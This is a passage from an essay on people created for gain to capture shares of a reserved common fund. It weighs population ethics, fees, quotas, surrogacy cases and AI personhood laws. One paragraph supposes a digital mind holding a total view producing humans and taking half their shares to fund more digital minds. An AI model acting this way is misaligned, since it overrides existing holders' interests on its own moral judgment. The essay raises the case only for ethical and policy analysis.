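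The philosopher Gregory Kavka gave a stark version of the problem in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982). In a society where slavery is legal, a slaveholder offers a couple $50,000 to have a child and hand it over as a slave. The couple had not planned to have children, but they agree because they want to buy a yacht. The child's life is hard but still worth living. The slaveholder clearly wrongs the child by keeping it enslaved. The couple also seem to have done something terrible, but they have not made the child worse off, because it would not have existed if they had refused.

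In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit made famous what he called the *non-identity problem*, the difficulty of explaining how an act can wrong someone who would not otherwise have existed and whose life is worth living. Waiting to conceive doesn't help a particular child, because if a couple conceive even a month later, a different egg and sperm meet and a different person is born. In the running example, a produced person keeps $250,000 after the producer has taken half of the diluted share. If that is enough for a good life, the producer can say that nobody is worse off for having been produced, though existing holders are certainly worse off.

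Parfit thought that an outcome could be worse even if it was worse for no particular person. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have worse lives than the others would have had. On this view, it is wrong for a producer to raise a thousand children in a bleak institution when it could have raised a different thousand in families. This principle doesn't settle whether a thousand extra people are better than none, and Parfit never found a theory of population that satisfied him.

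Kavka's own answer was that people must not treat a rational being, or the creation of one, merely as a means. On this view, the couple did wrong by creating a child only to get a yacht, even if the child is glad to be alive. The same objection applies to a company that orders a thousand babies for their income and takes no interest in what becomes of them. But people have always had children partly for other ends, such as help on a farm or company in old age, and most of them love the children anyway. It is hard to argue that a producer who took a small fee and gave the child a devoted family treated the child *merely* as a means.

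A reply based on rights does not depend on motives. In *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986), James Woodward argued that an act can violate someone's rights even if it leaves them better off. Suppose an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The refusal saved his life but still wronged him. In the same way, a producer who creates a child while planning to take the child's property may wrong the child, because the producer knows the plan includes violating the child's rights.

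Parfit answered that the person might later waive the right because they are glad to exist. This answer is less convincing if the producer has shaped what the person wants. Bostrom and Shulman, who distrust engineered consent, think people should not make a mind whose life will probably be miserable, whether or not that mind would endorse its own creation. The rights reply also does not cover a producer who takes nothing improper and lives on gifts from grateful adults, because that producer violates nobody's rights.

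Other philosophers appeal to the duties of parents. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), Seana Shiffrin imagines a rich man who drops gold from a plane as a gift to the people below. A piece breaks a stranger's arm. The stranger ends up richer and may be pleased overall, but never agreed to the risk, so the donor still owes compensation. Parents similarly impose the burdens of life on someone who can't consent, and Shiffrin thinks this gives them serious obligations to the child.

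On this view, someone who makes one child may be able to give that child years of attention, but someone who makes ten thousand has duties to each of them and can't personally perform them all. The producer might avoid this objection by finding good parents for every child, as some people do when they place a baby for adoption, but would then depend on those parents for any profit.

None of these replies proves that creating a person for gain always wrongs them, but they do imply that the most likely forms of the scheme are wrong, in which the producer makes people in bulk, raises them cheaply and takes what it can from them.

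The non-identity problem does little to justify refusing produced people their shares, because they already exist when the state decides and would be better off with the money. If their producer wronged them, the state would be denying victims a share because of what someone did to them.

### More people with less each

Even if producing people wrongs nobody, it could make the world better or worse by changing how many people there are and how well they live. A simple calculation shows how much theories of population ethics disagree.

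Suppose a person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their share, measured in multiples of the share that makes life barely worth living. A person at that level has a welfare of 0, and every doubling of the share adds about 0.69. If shares start at 100 times that level and people divide a fixed pool equally, the results are:

| Population | Share, as a multiple of the barely-worth-living level | Average welfare | Total welfare |
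|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 100 | 4.61 | 36.8 billion |
| 16 billion | 50 | 3.91 | 62.6 billion |
| 32 billion | 25 | 3.22 | 103 billion |
| 294 billion | 2.7 | 1.00 | 294 billion |

The second row matches the outcome with a lone producer, and the third matches unlimited competition. The table assumes that produced people keep their whole shares. If the lone producer takes half of each produced person's share and nobody benefits from that money, total welfare at a population of 16 billion falls from 62.6 billion to 57 billion.

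**A total view** ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, so it favours producing more people. Going from 8 billion to 16 billion people lowers the original population's welfare by 5.5 billion units and gives the new people 31.3 billion. The sum keeps rising until there are about 294 billion people, each with less than three times the share that makes life barely worth living. Many people find this hard to accept. Parfit called a more extreme version the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better.

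**An average view** implies the opposite, because the average falls from 4.61 to 3.91. On this view, adding a person who is less happy than average makes things worse, even if that person has a long and good life. Parfit showed that the view also has absurd results. If everyone were in agony, adding people whose agony was slightly milder would count as an improvement because it would raise the average.

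**A strict person-affecting view** counts only effects on people who already exist or will exist anyway. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, production is bad because existing people lose 5.5 billion units, and the new people's happiness is no reason to create them. The view's implications are less clear over longer periods, because large changes affect who meets whom and when they conceive. Later generations would therefore contain different people than would otherwise have existed, and those people couldn't say that production had made them worse off. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject the strict version, since it also implies no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

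Weaker versions give existing people extra weight but not absolute priority. Some are asymmetric: the prospect of a miserable life is a strong reason not to create someone, but the prospect of a happy life is no reason to create them. On an asymmetric view, it would be permissible to produce people who were treated well if existing holders lost nothing, but there would be a strong objection to producing children and raising them in misery.

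Person-affecting and total views differ on whether to produce people, but they need not differ on how to treat those people afterwards. Once produced people exist, their interests count like anyone else's. With 16 billion people and a fixed pool, equal shares give the highest total welfare, 62.6 billion. Someone could therefore consistently try to prevent production and still want to give every produced person a full share, although this raises the commitment problem again.

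By the same measure, the smaller guaranteed share reduces total welfare only slightly. If produced people have $200,000 each and the others have $800,000, total welfare is 59 billion, about 6% less than under equal division. Extra money adds little to a logarithmic measure when people already have plenty, and the measure omits any harm from belonging to a lower rank, which is the main objection to this policy.

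### Why a total view might prefer digital minds

Someone who holds a total view may still think that producing humans is a poor use of resources. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, one human's resources could support 120 digital minds. If each digital mind had the same welfare as a person with 50 times the share that makes life barely worth living, together they would produce about 469 units of welfare, compared with 3.9 for the human.

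This depends on digital minds being conscious and having lives as good as human ones. Hoel and Aguirre doubt that they are conscious, and if current or future systems feel nothing, the 469 units disappear. Shulman and Bostrom expect an even larger advantage than running costs suggest, because designers could give digital minds more pleasure, or preferences that are easier to satisfy.

The law would not let anyone spend the reserved share directly on digital minds. A digital mind with a total view might therefore produce humans, capture half of their shares and use the profit to run more digital minds. It would believe it was doing good by creating both the humans and the digital minds. Existing holders would still lose half of their shares. Shulman and Bostrom think that people who are unsure which theory of population is right should set aside at least some resources for existing humans,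 even if they suspect that digital minds would make better use of them.

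## Could controls on the producer stop the scheme?

To stop producers without reducing any child's share, a society can charge for births, limit their number or take the producers' profits. A large enough fee would make production unprofitable, and a cap on artificial wombs would keep it small. But a producer could evade most of these measures by recruiting people to pose as the parents or by moving to another country. Closing the list of shareholders on a set date would be much harder to evade, but it would also exclude children born later to ordinary parents.

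### Bonds and fees

Shulman and Bostrom suggest two rules for people who could make babies in a reactor. Parents might have to post a bond "adequate to meet the needs of offspring" before creating them, or the state might allocate reproductive permits under a quota.

A bond of that kind suits the problem they had in mind, parents who create children they can't support. It does much less to deter a producer who wants reserved shares. In the running example, the $125,000 the producer spends on each person already covers upbringing, so a bond that later pays for food and schooling adds almost nothing to the cost. An official might even decide that a child who owns $1 million has no unmet needs and set the bond at zero.

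A non-refundable fee would deter more. The first produced person brings a profit of $375,000, so a fee of that size removes the reason to start. Smaller fees only reduce the numbers:

| Fee per birth | People made by a lone producer | People made under unlimited competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 billion | 24 billion |
| $125,000 | 3.3 billion | 8 billion |
| $250,000 | 1.2 billion | 2.7 billion |
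| $375,000 | None | None |

These figures assume that the government spends the fees on something other than the pool. The fee would also have to rise with the value of a share. If each share grew to $28 million and production costs stayed the same, the fee would need to be nearly $13.9 million.

A fee equal to a whole share, paid into the pool, would protect existing holders even from producers who don't want money. Each new person would take $1 million and each fee would add $1 million, so nobody's share would shrink. No payment could stop new voters from diluting existing votes.

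A refundable bond deters less than a fee of the same size because the producer gets the money back. Suppose the producer deposits $375,000 and the state returns it 18 years later without interest. At 5% interest, the refund is worth about $156,000 on the day of the deposit, so the bond costs the producer about $219,000, and the producer still profits from the first person. The deposit would have to be about $642,000 to prevent that. If the state paid market interest on the deposit, even a huge bond would deter only producers who couldn't raise the cash or expected to forfeit it.

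Most parents could not afford to have children if the state charged a flat fee of $375,000. The state could let parents pay the fee from the child's share, but then a producer could do the same. The child would have $625,000 left, the producer would capture half of that, and it would still make a profit of about $187,000 on the first person it produced.

Exempting each couple's first three children would spare most families, though a couple with eight would owe almost $1.9 million. It would also give producers a reason to pay front parents up to $375,000 for each unused exemption.

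China's one-child policy shows what can happen when a state charges for births. Officials fined couples who exceeded the limit, and rich people could afford the fines. In 2014 the film director Zhang Yimou paid about 7.5 million yuan ($1.2 million) for having three children. Other parents hid their children. The 2010 census found roughly 13 million people without household registration, many of them born outside the limit. Unregistered people had trouble getting schooling and medical care. A fee meant for producers could leave children in the same position if parents who couldn't pay avoided registering them.

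### Permits under a quota

A quota fixes the number of births directly, so officials don't need to know what a share is worth or what the producer wants. If a society issues permits for 130 million births a year, roughly the number in the world today, and everyone obeys, producing people can't raise births above that number.

Produced children could still displace other children. In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed giving each woman permits for about 2.2 children and letting people trade them. In the running example, a producer would pay up to $375,000 for a permit, more than most couples could offer. Existing holders would lose nothing, but some of the children born each year would be produced for gain instead of born to parents who wanted them. A ban on trading would help, although a front parent could use a permit for the producer's benefit without formally selling it.

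Under a quota, the state must also decide what to do about a birth without a permit. Refusing the child a share would penalise the child, while paying the share would break the quota. Fining the parents would bring back the problems of a fee, and preventing the birth would require the state to police pregnancies.

### Counting artificial wombs

Licensing artificial wombs is less intrusive than licensing parents because it doesn't affect ordinary pregnancies. Each womb could deliver at most 1.4 babies a year, so a regulator who counts the machines can calculate the maximum number of births. A million machines running for 20 years would produce about 27 million people, which would reduce each share of a global pool divided among 8 billion people by about 0.3%. In a country of 100,000 people, a thousand machines could add more than 1% to the population every year.

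Britain already has some of the necessary controls. Clinics there need a licence to create embryos outside the body, and the regulator keeps a register of treatments. A licence for artificial wombs could require the operator to record each pregnancy and identify the intended parents before it begins.

Infertile couples might face higher prices or a long wait under this control, and the state would hold a list of everyone who had used a machine. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting this sort of intrusion, when governments inspect private computers, by using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access, report only whether a crime is taking place, and then discard its memories. A similar inspector could check a clinic's records, but somebody would still have to make sure the clinic had declared all its machines.

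Producers would mainly get around the rule by using unlicensed machines. A warehouse with 10,000 artificial wombs would probably attract attention through its deliveries, staff and waste, but a dozen in a private clinic might not. A producer could also go back to using surrogates.

### Checking repeat clients

The Los Angeles clerks who noticed Xu Bo's repeated petitions were not following any rule about numbers, and California law gives judges little time to ask about numbers. Assembly Bill 1396 (California Legislature, 2017) required courts to issue a parentage order "forthwith" once somebody petitions under a properly executed surrogacy agreement, unless specified conditions apply.

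A shared register could make such discoveries less dependent on luck. Courts in every state would enter the intended parents' names, and a judge could order an inquiry when one person had, say, five pregnancies under way. Checking before a clinic transfers an embryo would be better, because the surrogate is often already pregnant by the time a parentage petition reaches court, and refusing the petition may leave the baby without a legal parent.

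The Arcadia case shows that late intervention can leave children needing new homes. A Los Angeles court has decided not to return the 21 children to the couple, according to the Center for Bioethics and Culture (2026), which campaigns against surrogacy. The children will stay in foster care and will probably go to guardians or adoptive families.

Some repeat clients have ordinary reasons. Fertility and Sterility On Air's *Roundtable* discusses whether clients should use two surrogates at the same time. A couple who want two children close in age might do this, and a good register would let them explain why and continue.

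Surrogates could help enforce the rules. KQED's *Behind Commercial Surrogacy and Its Regulations in California* (2026) calls the mass-surrogacy cases an anomaly but reports a proposal for a surrogate's bill of rights, which could entitle a surrogate to know how many other women are carrying children for the same client. With that right, Kayla Elliott would have learned about the Arcadia couple's other children before agreeing to carry a child for them. The disclosure would not expose a producer who divided the work among many front parents, because each would appear to be a separate small client.

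### Limits per donor and per parent

Several countries limit how widely a clinic may use one donor's sperm or eggs. Britain allows ten families per donor, and France allows ten births. These rules are meant mainly to protect the children, who might otherwise have hundreds of half-siblings and unknowingly start a relationship with one.

National limits on sperm donation don't cap a donor's total across countries. In 2023 a court in The Hague ordered Jonathan Meijer, a Dutch donor thought to have at least 550 children, to stop donating to new parents, with a penalty of €100,000 for each breach. He had donated through several clinics, a foreign sperm bank and the internet. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE, 2026) published comments in which Sweden's health board strongly favoured international limits and the Dutch gynaecologists' society wanted a European rule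 or, preferably, a global one.

Even a global limit on the number of children per donor would barely slow a producer. If the limit were ten, a producer would need only a hundred sperm donors for a thousand children.

A limit on the number of children per intended parent would be more useful. India's 2021 surrogacy law comes close to a limit of one, since it generally admits only couples with no living child. If a society allowed each person four children through surrogacy or artificial wombs, a producer who paid each front parent $100,000 would add only $25,000 to the cost of each child, so small schemes would remain very profitable. But under the same limit, the lone producer in the running example would need 2 billion front parents to create 8 billion people. The limit would protect a global pool far better than a small national one.

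American legislators have responded to the mass-surrogacy reports in a different way. Scott Perry, the congressman behind one of the bills, cited a Chinese billionaire with 20 children and another man said to have more than 100, according to The Washington Times (2026). Yet none of the four measures described in ASRM's *The Current Landscape of International/Foreign Intended Parentage (IP) Exclusion Laws* limits the number of children:

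| Measure | Who could no longer be a client | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's FIRE Act | Citizens or residents of a "foreign country of concern" | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act, in Congress | Citizens of foreign adversaries, unless married to a US citizen or green-card holder | Democrats blocked it in the Senate on 30 July 2026 |
| H.R. 9132, in Congress | Most foreign nationals, with a similar exception for married couples | In a House committee as of June 2026 |
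| New Jersey's A4646 | People who neither reside lawfully in the state nor have had a lawful home there for 12 months | In committee as of spring 2026 |

*Democrats Block Sen. Scott's 'SAFE KIDS Act' as Support Grows* (Office of Sen. Rick Scott, 2026) reports the Senate vote. Florida's list of countries includes China, Russia and Iran. Conservative groups hope to regulate surrogacy in Texas on similar grounds of national security and birthright citizenship (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

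Florida's rule would void a contract with Xu Bo, but it would also void one with a Chinese couple who wanted a single child. It would not stop an American who wanted a hundred children, or a foreign producer who hired an American to pose as the parent. A foreign producer might also be able to use the exceptions for married couples.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) objects that such laws exclude people by nationality because of isolated cases and may leave children's parentage unsettled. ASRM represents a profession that earns money from surrogacy, but its concern about parentage is hard to dismiss, because a child may still be born after the contract is voided. It would prefer uniform rules against abusive conduct, with screening, independent lawyers and safeguards against trafficking. A limit on numbers would at least apply to everyone regardless of nationality.

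In *Moms who had children via surrogacy urge Texas to preserve the only way...*, Ma (2026) reports that mothers and surrogates in Texas would accept agency regulation and better contract protections, but warn against severe limits. A cap of four would hardly affect them, but a ban on surrogacy would.

### Laws against AI personhood

Some American laws already prevent an AI from acting as a producer in its own name. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status*, a 2022 law, provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". It does not change the status of corporations that Idaho recognised before July 2022.

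The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood*, in force since May 2024, is broader. A governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" artificial intelligence and ten other categories. The statute defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or any other legal person, which presumably include those of a parent. It defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens*, so produced people would count as human beings.

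Ohio's more detailed bill would prevent any AI system from being "granted the status of person or any form of legal personhood" (Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*). An AI couldn't marry, run a company or own property. The bill doesn't mention parents or guardians, but the ban on personhood would probably stop an AI from being either. The bill had not left its House committee by April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives, and will lapse at the end of the year unless it passes. A Missouri bill contains similar bans on AI spouses, managers and property owners (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*).

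These measures would do little to stop the scheme today, because companies and human owners can carry it out without any AI holding property or rights. Ohio's bill would attribute an AI's assets to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation", but that person could still run the scheme and keep the profit.

If digital minds turn out to have interests, bans like these would seriously harm them. In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of the state laws expires or provides for scientific review, and suggests that legislators should have to renew them after ten years. A court challenge to Utah's law was also pending in June 2026. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional.

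A narrower rule could allow only a human or an independent public body to control a child's share. That would exclude companies as well as AIs, and legislators wouldn't have to decide whether a machine can be conscious.

### Taking the profits

A court could make the producer hand over its gains to the produced person. Courts already treat disloyal trustees this way, sometimes even when the beneficiary lost nothing. Ohio's rule about assets would help because it would give the produced person a human or a company to sue.

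How well this deters a producer depends on the chance of being caught. If the producer only has to return the $500,000 it captured, producing the first person remains profitable until that chance reaches 75%. If it has to pay three times what it captured, a 25% chance is enough to remove the profit. A producer that has moved the money abroad, or has no other assets, has less to fear from either penalty.

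A producer's gains are also hard to identify. A gift from a grateful adult may be sincere, and a producer may overcharge only slightly for rent or school fees. If the law treated every benefit as suspect, ordinary parents might have to justify spending a child's money on a family holiday or a bigger flat. It would be fairer to investigate only people connected with unusual numbers of children. The time limit for bringing a claim should start when the produced person learns about the money, which may not happen until adulthood.

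A reward could encourage front parents to report the producer. If front parents could keep their fee and receive part of any penalty, each new recruit would increase the producer's risk of being reported. But some people might make false accusations to collect the reward, and the children could lose the only carers they knew.

Confiscation is easier to defend than refusing the produced person a share, because it improves that person's position. But the person still holds a share, so other people in a fixed pool don't recover what they lost. Confiscation also doesn't stop producers who want votes, soldiers or believers.

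### Closing the list

A society could reserve the pool for people alive on a set date. Anybody born later would have no share, so a producer couldn't claim any of the pool by creating more people. Officials would have to check only each person's identity and date of birth, not the producer's motive.

The cutoff date would have to come soon after the announcement. If the society gave five years' notice, producers would hurry to create people before the deadline. With less than nine months' notice, they would not have time to start and complete new pregnancies.

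The United States did something similar when it settled Alaska Native land claims in 1971. Congress transferred about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new Native corporations, and generally gave shares only to Alaska Natives alive on 18 December that year. Children born later could inherit shares or receive them as gifts but had no right to their own. Many families came to think this unfair. Congress later let the corporations issue shares to the younger generation, and several did so after their shareholders voted for it. If the same happened with a global reservation, producers might reasonably expect the list of eligible people to reopen.

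The price for ordinary families would be severe. About 130 million babies are born each year, and all of them would be excluded, however loving their parents were. The society would also have to decide what happens when a holder dies:

- If the share disappears, humanity's reservation is gone in little more than a century.
- If the surviving holders divide it, the last of them ends up owning everything.
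- If the holder's children inherit it, the result is division by family line, with the unequal shares that follow.

A closed list at least treats produced people no worse than anyone else born after the date. It makes most sense as compensation for people who lost their jobs or savings when digital minds arrived. If the purpose is to give humans a secure place in a mostly digital world, it fails because it excludes the next generation. Applying it to votes would eventually end democracy, because nobody born after the date could ever vote.

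### The right to have children

Fees and quotas interfere with the decision to have children, one of the most personal that people make. Governments have an ugly record of controlling reproduction, including forced sterilisation and abortion, and a law written for billionaires might later apply to the poor or to an unpopular minority. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that limits on digital reproduction would infringe reproductive liberty if a state applied them to humans.

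Bostrom and Shulman reply that if limits would be acceptable for humans with the same powers, they may be acceptable for digital minds too. They compare this with campaign finance law, which may restrict the free speech of billionaires and corporations because they can spend so much more than other people.

For the reserved-share scheme, this argument supports a limit that depends on how many people somebody can create. The limit would apply to a digital mind with 10,000 artificial wombs and to a human billionaire with the same equipment, but not to ordinary couples. Bostrom and Shulman also think that once AIs can reproduce industrially, a universal safety net would require rules on reproduction in the short run. For biological humans, such rules become urgent only if full artificial wombs become common.

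Shulman and Bostrom predict that human societies would restrict the reactor, but this doesn't show that the restriction would be just, because societies also adopt unjust laws, such as China's one-child policy. The case for a limit has to rest on the harm to the children and to everyone who depends on the common fund. That harm is large when one producer makes a million people, but tiny when a couple has a fifth child.

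A company has an even weaker claim, because it has no family life to protect. A digital mind might sincerely want to love and raise a human child, but it could do that under a limit of one or two, so neither it nor a company needs the freedom to create thousands.

### Places that do not enforce the rules

When Thailand barred foreigners from commercial surrogacy in 2015, much of the business moved to Cambodia, which later passed its own law against it, according to Khaosod English's *Japanese Father of 13 Thai Surrogate Children Veiled in Mystery*. Mitsutoki Shigeta had several children by surrogates in Cambodia too.

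The Cambodian crackdown punished the surrogates heavily but could not reach their foreign clients. In 2018 the police arrested more than 30 pregnant surrogates, and a court later released them on condition that they raise the children themselves.

The surrogacy business could survive even if only some of the people who would have hired a Thai surrogate travelled elsewhere. A global reserved share would make the problem worse, because a child born in the most permissive country would have the same claim as a child born anywhere else. A small state could charge producers $50,000 per birth, far less than a $375,000 fee elsewhere, and earn $50 billion from a million births, while the rest of the world would bear nearly all the dilution.

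One remedy is to fix each country's part of the reservation on the day the reservation begins. Suppose a country of 10 million people receives $10 trillion. If it then lets producers create another 10 million people, each person's share falls from $1 million to $500,000, and no other country loses anything. Its citizens would therefore have a strong reason to demand that it enforce controls on producers. But a country whose population doubled through ordinary births would suffer the same loss, and a dictator who was also the producer might not care. Produced people who emigrated would have to keep drawing on their birth country's allotment, or other countries would pay for them.

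A settlement in space could be harder to control than any country. Even a radio message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. Hein and Baxter describe a probe that would carry embryos and raise the first colonists by machine. The operator of such a probe could create thousands of people and also run their schools and courts, so it might capture nearly all of each colonist's share.

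A society could fix the settlement's part of the reservation before launch. Extra births there then wouldn't reduce anyone's share at home, but they could still reduce the settlers' shares. It could also send a digital inspector with the probe, but the inspector would have to run on hardware that the operator could switch off.
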